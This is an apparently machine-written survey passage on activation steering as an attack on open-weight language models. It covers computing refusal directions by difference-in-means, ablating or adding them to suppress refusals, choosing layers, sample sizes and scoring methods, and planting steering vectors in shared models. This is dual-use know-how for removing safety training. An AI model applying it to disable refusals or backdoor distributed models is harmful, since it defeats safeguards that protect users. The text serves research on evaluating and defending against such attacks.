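# Activation steering as an attack on open-weight language models

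## What activation steering is and what an attacker needs

Activation steering is a method of controlling a language model by altering the numbers it computes while it generates text. The model represents each piece of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector in dozens of stages before it produces the next word. Steering adds a chosen vector at one of those stages, or removes part of the existing one, which shifts the output towards a topic, a mood or another language, or away from refusing. Researchers developed the method partly to make models more truthful and less toxic, but it can also do the opposite. An attacker can use it on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers fixed by training), because anyone who downloads the model controls every step of its computation.

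### The residual stream, the chat template and refusal

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a place in the sequence, its token position, and for each position the model keeps one running vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation compactly. The vector at position i starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. It then passes through the layers, of which the chat models they studied have between 18 and 80, and each layer adds to it twice:

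x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each layer reads the running vector and adds its own contribution, which is why researchers call the vector the residual stream. Below, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

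This design explains why a crude intervention can change a whole answer. A vector added at one layer is available to every later layer, and attention carries its effects to later tokens.

As *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates, a chatbot program places the user's message inside a larger prompt, often with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator) and labels that mark who is speaking. This fixed pattern is called the chat template. A few template tokens follow the user's last word, typically a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the model's. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on these tokens because by then the model has processed the entire request but has not begun its answer. The tokens are also the same in every request, which makes their activations easy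 to compare.

A model trained only to predict web text will continue nearly anything. It learns to refuse when developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, some of them for requests that the model should decline. This training often produces what Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call refusal mechanisms, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Arditi and colleagues observed that each chat model opens its refusals with a small set of characteristic phrases, so few that they could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probabilities of the first token alone. A steered model will often answer a request it refused before steering, so fine-tuning evidently leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

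### Addition and ablation

Steering comes down to two operations. Addition is

x' = x + αv

where x is an activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, the number that sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The vector usually comes from the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, which the next section explains. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, give v a length of one and set α as a multiple of the average length of the activations at the chosen layer, because a push that is large in one model may be negligible in another.

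Directional ablation removes a direction:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂ is a vector of length one, and r̂·x is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then sum), which measures how far x extends along r̂. The formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between ablation and addition. Suppose x = (4, 3) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so ablation subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) and leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose dot product with r̂ is zero. Adding −2r̂ instead subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (2.8, 1.4), which still has a component of 2.8 along r̂. A second activation, (1, 0.5), has a component of only 1 along r̂. Ablation again reduces the component to zero, leaving (0.4, −0.3), but adding −2r̂ overshoots to (−0.2, −1.1), where the component is −1. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while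 ablation moves each one by exactly as much as is needed to remove its component along r̂. Ablation removes one dimension, which is half of the space in this example but very little of a stream with thousands of dimensions. This is one reason to expect that a model can lose a direction and still work.

The operations also differ in where researchers apply them. Arditi and colleagues apply both at all token positions, but they add a vector at only one layer. They ablate at every layer so that no later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream. Others add the vector only at the last token, or skip the chat template's marker tokens.

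Steering strength is hard to set. Wang and Shu (2024) explain in *Trojan Activation Attack* that too little leaves the output unchanged, while too much makes the text incoherent. They had no theory for the right value and searched a range by trial, scoring both the effect and the quality of the text. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous steering is concerns how wide the range of strengths is between those two failures.

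Activation steering is older than its use against safety training. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the weights of a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used gradient descent to find a vector that would make it write a particular sentence. They recovered the sentences almost perfectly, but each one needed its own search. They could also turn unfavourable reviews favourable by adding the difference between two average vectors, though the text began to repeat itself at high strengths. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a search in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the activations for one short prompt from those for another (such as "Hate" from "Love"), scaled the difference and added it during generation, and they reported less toxic text as one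 result. By the end of that year, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) listed uses ranging from making text more loving to making it more truthful. Wang and Shu then applied the same arithmetic to aligned chat models, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 such models.

### What the attacker must have

An attacker needs the model's weights and control of the inference code, the program that runs a prompt through the model's layers, to change activations at every step of generation. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's chat window cannot do this unless the company offers steering as a feature. Korznikov and colleagues used this exception to get a production model to comply with a harmful request, steering it through a public interface.

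*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) introduces a search for a string that, when added after a prompt, moves the model's activations to where a steering vector would have put them. A string reproduced the effect almost perfectly for a vector that makes a model answer in German, but the match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusal. The search still requires target activations from a model whose internals are open, but an attacker can use the finished string without access to the internals at generation time.

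Steering needs no training run, altered weights or cleverly worded prompt. Wang and Shu assume an attacker who cannot afford fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues estimate that disabling refusal in a model with 70 billion parameters costs under $5 of computing and requires no examples of harmful answers. (They wrote the ablation permanently into the weights, which has the same effect as performing it during generation.) Searching for an adversarial suffix, the prompt attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, takes far more computing per request. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card to produce one test case against a model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker can compute a steering vector once and apply it to any request.

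An attacker who has the weights also controls the prompt template and can drop the system prompt, which matters a great deal for some models. When Arditi and colleagues ablated refusal in Llama-2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, it complied with 22.6% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Alibaba's Qwen 7B hardly changed (79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without). An attack success rate measured with the developer's system prompt can therefore understate what someone with a copy of the model can do.

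How much new danger this adds is debatable. Arditi and colleagues judge that their method makes removing safety training only marginally easier, because people could already do it by fine-tuning open weights. That seems right for a user who steers their own copy, where the potential victims are whoever the output later harms. It is less persuasive when someone steers a model and passes it on. In the scenario Wang and Shu describe, the attacker publishes the compromised model on a sharing platform or behind a web service, and people with no bad intentions send it ordinary questions. A prompt attack there would need an extra layer to hide the altered prompt from them, whereas a steering vector leaves the prompt unchanged. The possible harms are also different, since Wang and Shu target truthfulness and bias as well as harmful compliance. A later section covers vectors hidden in shared models,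 and until then the attacker is mostly a user with a private copy.

### The test sets

Studies of such users mostly measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a response scored as compliance. The requests come largely from three public collections.

| Test set | Contents | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions | The exact string; for instructions, a reasonable attempt, with human judgement where needed |
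| HarmBench (2024) | 510 behaviours in seven subject categories, 110 of them with images | A clear attempt, even a faulty one, according to a trained classifier; copyright cases need an actual match |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and 100 benign ones on the same topics | The verdict of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model, under a fixed prompt |

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench overlap. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took 18% of its harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and HarmBench's 200 "standard" behaviours follow the pattern of AdvBench. High scores on all three are therefore not independent confirmations. The overlap is a particular problem for steering because researchers often compute a vector from one collection and test it on another. Arditi and colleagues filtered their data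 so that no instruction appeared in both the data used to compute the vector and the data used to test it.

Evaluations of activation steering tend to leave out the most demanding part of HarmBench, its 100 contextual behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues included these requests, which come with specific background material, to test for help that a search engine could not give. One of them spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 randomly sampled behaviours from each set, and found answers for half of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual sample. Arditi and colleagues tested only on 159 standard behaviours, so their results cover requests whose answers are easier to find online.

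JailbreakBench includes a benign half to detect models that refuse too much, since a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the harmful half. Llama-2 declined more than 60% of the benign requests. With only 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two vectors is weak evidence that one works better.

### Keywords and judges

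The older way to score a response is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a success for the attacker. The alternative is to have a judge model, either a language model or a classifier, read the response and label it safe or harmful.

A steered model might answer a request for a forged doctor's note with "Certainly! A doctor's note is a note. Doctors write notes, and notes are from doctors." The keyword rule would count this as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a competent judge would count it as a failure because it contains no forgery. If the reply instead began "I'm sorry you are having such a hard week" and went on to provide a usable note, the keyword rule would count it as a refusal and the judge would count it as harmful.

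Arditi and colleagues found real cases of both kinds, so they report two scores, one based on phrases and one from Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. One of their examples shows that judges can also disagree with each other. A steered model gave confident instructions for a weapon that could not have worked, and Llama Guard 2 classified the response as safe. Under HarmBench's rule, a clear attempt counts even when its content is wrong, to separate a model's willingness from its competence.

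The keyword rule often disagrees with human labels. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak responses, added 100 benign examples, and tested six scoring methods on the combined set. The keyword rule agreed with the labels 56.0% of the time and counted 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time and counted 11.6% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2 agreed 87.7% of the time, while the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful cases. The jailbreak responses came from prompt attacks, and steering produces more half-broken text, so the methods may rank differently on steered models.

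Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens a model generates could shift keyword-based success rates by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer has more room for a refusal phrase. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

Newer results also depend on how success is measured. The refusal-suppressing strings in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* succeeded when judged by the absence of refusal phrases, but only partly succeeded under the stricter HarmBench classifier. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry effort at standardisation, choices outside the attacks can still influence results, which makes it hard to tell a robust system from a lenient test. For steering, the most influential choice is how to score gibberish. Korznikov and colleagues instruct their judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, to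 label incoherent or repetitive responses safe. Checked against human labels, the judge had a precision of 94%, meaning that about one in seventeen of the responses it called harmful was not. Precision does not measure how many harmful responses the judge missed.

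## Computing a steering vector from contrasting examples

Most steering vectors are computed from two sets of texts that differ in one property, such as harmful and harmless requests. This involves running the model on both sets, averaging each set's activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracting one average from the other. The arithmetic is simple and requires no training. It is harder to find texts that differ only in the intended property and a layer where the difference affects what the model writes.

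### The difference in means

For a given layer and token position, Arditi and colleagues average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones:

μ = (1/n) Σ x(harmful request)

ν = (1/m) Σ x(harmless request)

r = μ − ν

The vector r is the difference-in-means, which is the average activation on the harmful set minus the average on the harmless set. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that rises when the model is about to refuse and one that rises when the text concerns computers. If a harmful set full of hacking requests averages (6, 5) and a harmless set of everyday requests averages (2, 2), the difference is (4, 3), which points partly towards refusal and partly towards computing. If the harmless set contained ordinary computer questions instead, it might average (2, 5), and the difference would be (4, 0). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets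 share, but any other difference between them stays in the vector along with refusal.

The vector r points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. That length is a natural steering strength, because adding r once to the harmless average gives exactly the harmful average. Arditi and colleagues add r at this length to make a model refuse harmless requests. However, length is a poor guide to which layer to use. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) measured activations that grow steeply with depth, so a long r in a late layer may be small relative to the activations around it.

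*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives an equivalent way to compute r, which is to subtract the harmless average from each harmful activation and then average the differences. This makes it easier to see how individual requests vary around r. If a model represents its refusals in very different ways, the average may describe few of them well.

Each combination of layer and template token yields its own r, so a model with 80 layers and five template tokens yields 400 candidates. Arditi and colleagues scored every candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests not used to compute the averages. They chose the vector whose ablation most reduced the chance of refusal on the harmful requests. They also required that adding the vector cause refusals on harmless requests, and that ablating it barely change the model's next-token probabilities there. These checks need only the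 probabilities of an answer's first token, and the selection took about an hour for the largest models. The best of 400 candidates on 32 requests is partly lucky, so its score on those requests will tend to overstate how well it works.

Vu and Nguyen chose the candidate vector whose direction was closest to those of the candidates from other layers, without running any trial interventions. They reasoned that a direction that is similar across many layers is a stable estimate, but they accept that hand-tuning might work better.

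### What each contrast carries into the vector

Attacks on refusal usually contrast harmful with harmless requests, which needs no example answers, so nobody has to write harmful text. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, defines the two sets as harmful requests that the model refuses and benign requests that it answers. Harm and refusal always occur together under that definition, so subtraction cannot show whether the vector represents the danger in the request or the decision to decline it. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

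The two sets also tend to differ in subject and phrasing. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions that includes grammar exercises and requests for speeches, while many of their harmful requests concern break-ins, fraud and malicious software. Using harmless requests on the same topics, like those in the benign half of JailbreakBench, should cancel more of these differences.

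Comparing refusing and complying answers to the same request removes the effect of its topic, but the vector may pick up the stock phrases of refusals or the length and format of the answers. According to Arditi and colleagues, a vector that Panickssery and colleagues (2023) computed from multiple-choice answers changed refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in longer written answers. Contrasting refusing and complying answers also requires examples of compliance, which for harmful requests means harmful text.

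If different writers produce the two sets of examples, the steering vector can capture the difference between the writers as well as the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the examples that contained the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the examples without it. The difference-in-means of the activations separated such texts with a score of 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so much of the contrast was evidently in word choice.

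Another way to get a steering vector is to run the same text through an aligned model and an unaligned one and subtract their activations, so that no difference in wording affects the result. Wang and Shu's Trojan Activation Attack, covered in a later section, uses this kind of contrast. The vector still includes every other difference between the two models, which could mean tone, formatting and general helpfulness as well as safety. The subtraction also makes sense only if both models use the same directions to represent the same things, which is plausible when they are derived from one base model and doubtful otherwise.

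Opposite system prompts work well for character traits, which may have no natural collection of examples. To get a vector for malice, the builder asks the model the same questions twice, once under a system prompt that demands malice and once under a prompt that forbids it. The vector may then reflect the instruction itself, or an exaggerated version of the trait, since a model told to be malicious may play a villain. Varying the wording of the prompts reduces the influence of any particular phrasing, but one set of answers still comes from a model instructed to misbehave.

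### Choosing the layer and the token

Activations in early layers reflect too little of a request's meaning to give a useful steering vector. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, trained a simple classifier at every layer to tell harmful requests from safe ones. In chat models with safety training, accuracy passed 95% about a third of the way through the layers and exceeded 98% near the end. Accuracy was much lower in a model without safety training. They also altered single layers of a Llama-2 model. The attack success rate rose when they changed a layer where the classifier could tell the two kinds of request apart, but not when they changed the first layer.

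Late layers also contain the information, but changing it there has less effect on the answer. Wu and colleagues tested each method at two depths, one a little before the middle of the model and one about three quarters of the way through. Averaged over two models, difference-in-means detected concepts almost equally well at both depths (0.95 and 0.93). But its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.31 at the earlier depth to 0.17 at the later one.

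One likely reason is that the last layers are turning the activation into a particular next word. Ablating a direction there might only stop the model from writing the "I" of "I cannot", which could be mistaken for a change in its decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason. Vu and Nguyen found that the refusal signal emerged gradually, leveled off and then spiked just before the output. They suspect that the spike reflects a final filtering step, and they excluded that point. There are also fewer layers left to act on a late change.

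Nine of the 13 vectors that Arditi and colleagues selected came from layers between 40% and 65% of the way through the model. The selected layers tended to be near the middle, but they ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through. Because Arditi and colleagues excluded late layers, their results don't show how badly those layers would have done. Xu and colleagues raised the success rate by changing a layer close to the end, but they scored that test by keywords, which can't distinguish a model that decided not to refuse from one that was only kept from using a refusal phrase.

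They also found that the effect of altering a single layer can fade. Their classifier's estimated likelihood that the request was harmful fell at that layer, then rose again over the following layers. Altering several neighbouring layers prevented the recovery. This result is consistent with the practice of ablating a direction at every layer.

The token position matters because attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The words that show which kind of bar is meant come after "bar", so the activation at "bar" cannot reflect them. Likewise, a request may become harmful only at its last word, and an activation from an earlier word cannot reflect that. Activations at the template tokens can, because those tokens follow the whole request.

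Arditi and colleagues got the best vector from the last template token in nine of their 13 models and from an earlier template token in the other four. Vu and Nguyen used only the final input token. Someone contrasting answers can average the activations over all the answer tokens, as Wu and colleagues did over their training texts. Averaging suits a style or topic that persists throughout an answer, whereas the decision to refuse largely shows in the first few words.

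### How other kinds of vector compare

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is the most useful comparison of the difference-in-means with other methods, because every method had the same task. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, to answer ordinary instructions while each method pushed the answers towards a concept. They used 500 concepts for each layer they tested, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it drops sharply if any one of them is low. For the steering methods, they used half of the test instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

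| Method | 2B model, earlier layer | 2B model, later layer | 9B model, earlier layer | 9B model, later layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Learned vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
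| Linear classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Learned vector (SSV) | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

These figures measure how well a method adds a topic, not how well it suppresses refusal. Prompting's lead is the result least likely to carry over to suppressing refusal. Models learn to follow instructions, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, but safety training teaches them to refuse harmful ones.

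### Directions from trained classifiers

A linear classifier estimates the probability that an activation x comes from a harmful request:

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b to make the estimates match the labels. The classifier's boundary between the two classes is flat, and w is perpendicular to it. Training uses the same labelled texts as the difference-in-means method and takes very little compute once the activations are recorded.

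*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) shows that ablating the difference-in-means vector r amounts to an attack on a particular classifier, whose boundary passes through the origin at right angles to r. Ablation moves each activation by the shortest route to that boundary, where the classifier favours neither class.

Xu and colleagues go further and move activations across the boundary. For each activation, they calculate the smallest step along w that makes the estimated probability of harm negligible. The formula automatically sets the steering strength, which is zero for requests the classifier already rates as safe.

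Xu and colleagues trained on 140 harmful and 140 safe requests and tested on two sets of 50. On Llama-2 7B and the AdvBench subset, GPT-4 judged 92% of their method's answers useful, against 86% for Representation Engineering, which takes the main axis of variation among differences between activations. That gap is three answers out of 50. The difference in text quality was much larger, with language flaws in 2% of answers against 44%. In their own tests, choosing the strength and layers automatically accounted for up to 20 points of the reduction in flaws. They did not compare their method with plain difference-in-means, so the study cannot establish that a classifier finds a better direction.

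The difference-in-means mostly does better in direct comparisons. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the linear classifier detected concepts about as well as the difference-in-means (0.940 against 0.942) but scored less than half as high on steering. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against ablation, compares the two-class difference-in-means for refusal in an undefended model with a "whitened" direction, which corrects for how much activations vary along each axis. The whitened direction separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but ablating it raised the harm score from 0.08 to only 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the difference-in-means at the same layer and strength.

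A small example suggests why the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests may not be the best one for steering. Suppose harmful requests raise one number in the activation by 4 on average, but this number also varies widely for other reasons. They raise a second number by only 1, but it varies very little otherwise. A classifier will rely mainly on the second number because it is the more dependable sign. The difference-in-means is (4, 1), which points mostly along the first number. If the model's later layers respond mainly to the first number, a push along the classifier's direction will have little effect on them.

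Classifiers do sometimes win. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, computed both kinds of vector from 50 positive and 50 negative answers for each of 150 concepts, ranging from the use of emojis to whole personas. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer was coherent and showed the concept. Averaged over all the strengths they tried, the success rates were:

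| Model | Difference-in-means | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The classifier's two wins are narrow, and they depend on which strengths were averaged. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths for the difference-in-means vector and 18 for the classifier's. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the classifier's vector needed roughly 20 times the strength of the difference-in-means vector to have a similar effect. On the Llama model, it needed less than a twentieth of the strength it needed on the other two. A strength that works for one kind of vector is therefore a poor guide to the right strength for another, even in the same model.

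### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them correspond to recognisable topics or styles that nobody specified in advance. After training, a language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

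Jørgensen and Hansen steer by fixing a feature at a chosen value α. If the feature's current value is z and its direction is d, their procedure reduces to

x' = x + (α − z)d

This is ordinary addition with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. Wu and colleagues added d at a fixed strength.

Training autoencoders takes a lot of computation because it requires activations from a very large amount of text and a separate autoencoder for each layer. An attacker can skip this step if someone has already published autoencoders for the model, as Google did for Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope. For other models, the attacker might have to train an autoencoder before finding any useful features.

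In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, steering with features scored 0.165, well below the 0.239 for the difference-in-means. They suspected that poor labels were part of the reason, so they also used their labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The score fell to 0.157, another case in which better detection did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen dispute how much this reveals about the features. They matched features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the strength separately for each. On several sites, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark, far above the difference-in-means. Prompting still did better. Processing one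 site's data could take up to 24 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result does more to restore confidence in the features than to help an attacker. They began with features and kept the topics that these matched well, whereas Wu and colleagues began with a list of concepts and had to find a feature for each. An attacker who wants to suppress refusal must likewise find a feature for that one behaviour. Stack Exchange tags are also simpler concepts than many of the original labels, and prompting worked better on them too. But when they measured only whether the intended topic appeared, the features nearly matched prompting, so easier topics do not explain all of the features' improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

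### Vectors learned by gradient descent

The remaining option is to search for the vector that best produces the desired text. The builder adds a trial vector during generation, measures the probability of the target answers, and adjusts the vector to raise it. Each adjustment requires a backward pass through the model, so the search takes far more compute than taking two averages. It also needs target answers, which an attacker who wants harmful compliance would have to write or obtain.

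How well a trained vector steers depends heavily on its training objective. SSV, the simplest version in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, maximises only the probability of the target answers, and it came last. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect where the concept is present in the text and to make the target answers more probable when the model adds the vector in proportion to how strongly it detects the concept. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference-in-means, and on the smaller Gemma model at the earlier layer it nearly equalled LoRA (0.633 against 0.637). This is the clearest published case of another kind of vector beating the difference-in-means on a like-for-like test, though only for adding topics to the output of small models. The advantage shrank in later layers, so training did not remove the dependence on depth.

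Gradient descent can also refine an existing vector. Refusal Direction Optimization searches for a better refusal direction and covers both subtracting and ablating it. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* describes the method as an extension of the difference-in-means attack.

Chen and colleagues use a search that needs neither target answers nor labelled contrasts. They look for directions that, when added in an early layer, cause a large and consistent shift in a later one across many prompts, and they penalise directions that resemble each other. The search does not specifically target refusal. Across the three models they tested, between 62 and 94 of 128 such directions produced a harmful answer to an average harmful request. With 512 directions the number rose to between 148 and 267, but the share that worked fell in all three models. The directions were nearly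 at right angles to each other, so they were not small variations on one vector. Chen and colleagues wanted this variety to train a defence against unfamiliar attacks, and they did not compare individual directions with the difference-in-means. The search does not label its directions, so its users must still generate answers with each one to learn what it does.

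## How few examples are enough

In practice, a few dozen examples can give a good estimate of a steering vector, and ten can give a usable one, even though an activation has thousands of entries. The builder is estimating only the average difference between two sets of activations, and most of the random variation among examples is in directions that have little to do with that difference.

### The error in an average

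Suppose n harmful requests and n harmless ones are chosen independently. Let δ be the true mean difference, the vector that unlimited examples of the same two kinds would give. Let Σ be the within-set covariance, which describes how activations vary around their own set's average, and assume it is the same for both sets. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the total variance, or the average squared distance between an activation and its set's average.

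The computed vector r is the true difference plus a sampling error e:

r = δ + e

Averaging n activations divides their variance by n, and subtracting one independent average from another adds the two variances:

average of ‖e‖² = tr(Σ)/n + tr(Σ)/n = 2 tr(Σ)/n

If the variation is spread over many dimensions, e is nearly at right angles to δ, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of r:

‖r‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n

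The cosine of the angle between r and δ, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is then the length of δ divided by the length of r:

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + 2 tr(Σ)/(n‖δ‖²))

The formula depends on how large the total variance is compared with the squared distance between the two averages, and the number of dimensions does not appear in it. If this ratio were 5, a value chosen only for illustration, the distance from a typical activation to its own set's average would be about 2.2 times the distance between the two averages.

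| Examples per side | Cosine with δ | Length of error, relative to δ | Share of δ left after ablating r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.16 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.41 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 17% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 7% |

Even the cosine of 0.30 from a single example per side is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative.

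The last two columns show why addition tolerates a small sample better than ablation does. On average, the component of r along δ equals δ for any n. Adding r therefore moves an activation by the full intended amount, plus a sideways push from the error, and ten examples reduce that push to the length of δ. Ablation has no strength setting to increase, and it removes only what lies along r, so when r is slightly wrong, part of δ remains. With ten examples per side, half of δ would remain, and whether a model still refuses depends on how its later layers use what is left.

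The formula is less reliable if most of the variation lies in a few directions, because one of them may be close to δ, and the error will then distort the estimate less predictably. Some of what the formula counts as error may also matter to the behaviour. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* defines refusal as the average difference plus the directions in which individual harmful requests vary around it, and averaging more requests does not recover those directions.

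### Matched pairs

A builder can reduce the error without adding examples by matching them. If each harmful request has a harmless partner with the same topic, length and phrasing, the two activations share much of their variation, and the subtraction cancels it. Let ρ be the correlation between partners, assumed equal in every dimension. The variance of the difference falls from 2 tr(Σ) to 2(1 − ρ) tr(Σ), so the cosine becomes

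1/√(1 + 2(1 − ρ) tr(Σ)/(n‖δ‖²))

With ρ = 0.8 and the same illustrative ratio of 5, ten pairs give a cosine of 0.91. Reaching that cosine with unmatched examples would take 50 per side.

Multiple-choice questions allow the closest matching between the two prompts in a pair, because everything before the answer letter is identical. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) runs each question twice, with a different answer letter appended each time, and subtracts one run's activations at that letter from the other's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds its pairs in the same way, with one answer that matches the target behaviour and one that does not.

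Matching pairs this tightly also has a drawback. If the answer that shows the trait were always labelled A, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters A and B. More pairs with the same flaw would only estimate that mixture more precisely, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a badly chosen contrast. The harmful set full of hacking requests in the previous section has the same problem. Its difference of (4, 3) pointed partly towards computing, and the cosine between (4, 3) and the pure refusal direction (1, 0) is 0.8, which more hacking requests would not raise.

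Examples that share a source also add less information than independent ones. Suppose a builder has 100 answers on one side, 20 from each of five system prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction for clustered samples divides 100 by 1 + 19 × 0.2, which gives the equivalent of about 21 independent examples. Adding ten new prompts would help more than adding 100 answers to the existing five.

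### The sizes that researchers use

If the ratio is anywhere near 5, the 128 requests per side that Arditi and colleagues averaged for the refusal direction are well into the flat part of the curve. Li, Fastowski and colleagues reused that design for their refusal directions. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) computed a compliance vector from 50 contrasting pairs. Korznikov and colleagues combined 20 random vectors, which involve no contrasting examples.

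These counts leave out the separate requests used to choose a layer and token position, another 32 per side for Arditi and colleagues. They drew their harmful requests from four existing collections, so both numbers were easy to reach. Needing only a few examples matters more for behaviours that have no ready-made collection, such as an unusual character trait. A person could also write enough harmful requests in an afternoon, so keeping datasets of them out of circulation would do little to prevent this kind of attack.

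Returns diminish quickly in practice. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) steered two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards behaviours tested by multiple-choice questions. The study computed vectors from 20% (160 samples), 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training questions. All five performed almost identically, and the results had begun to converge at around 100 samples. This fits the formula, in which going from 160 to 800 examples per side raises the cosine only from 0.97 to 0.99 when the ratio is 5.

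In the same study, a vector made from a single pair did much worse and did not generalise well to the multiple-choice questions. The pair consisted of short descriptions of the desired behaviour and its opposite, following the method of Turner and colleagues. The poor result may be due to sampling error, or to using descriptions of the behaviour rather than answers that display it.

This arithmetic does not apply when gradient descent fits a vector to one example, because there is no averaging. The error depends instead on how many different vectors would produce the target text and which of them the search finds. Subramani and colleagues showed that a single target sentence can be enough to fit a vector that reproduces it. This is weak evidence of a general change in behaviour, since the vector may not affect the model's responses to other requests.

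### More examples allow a stronger push

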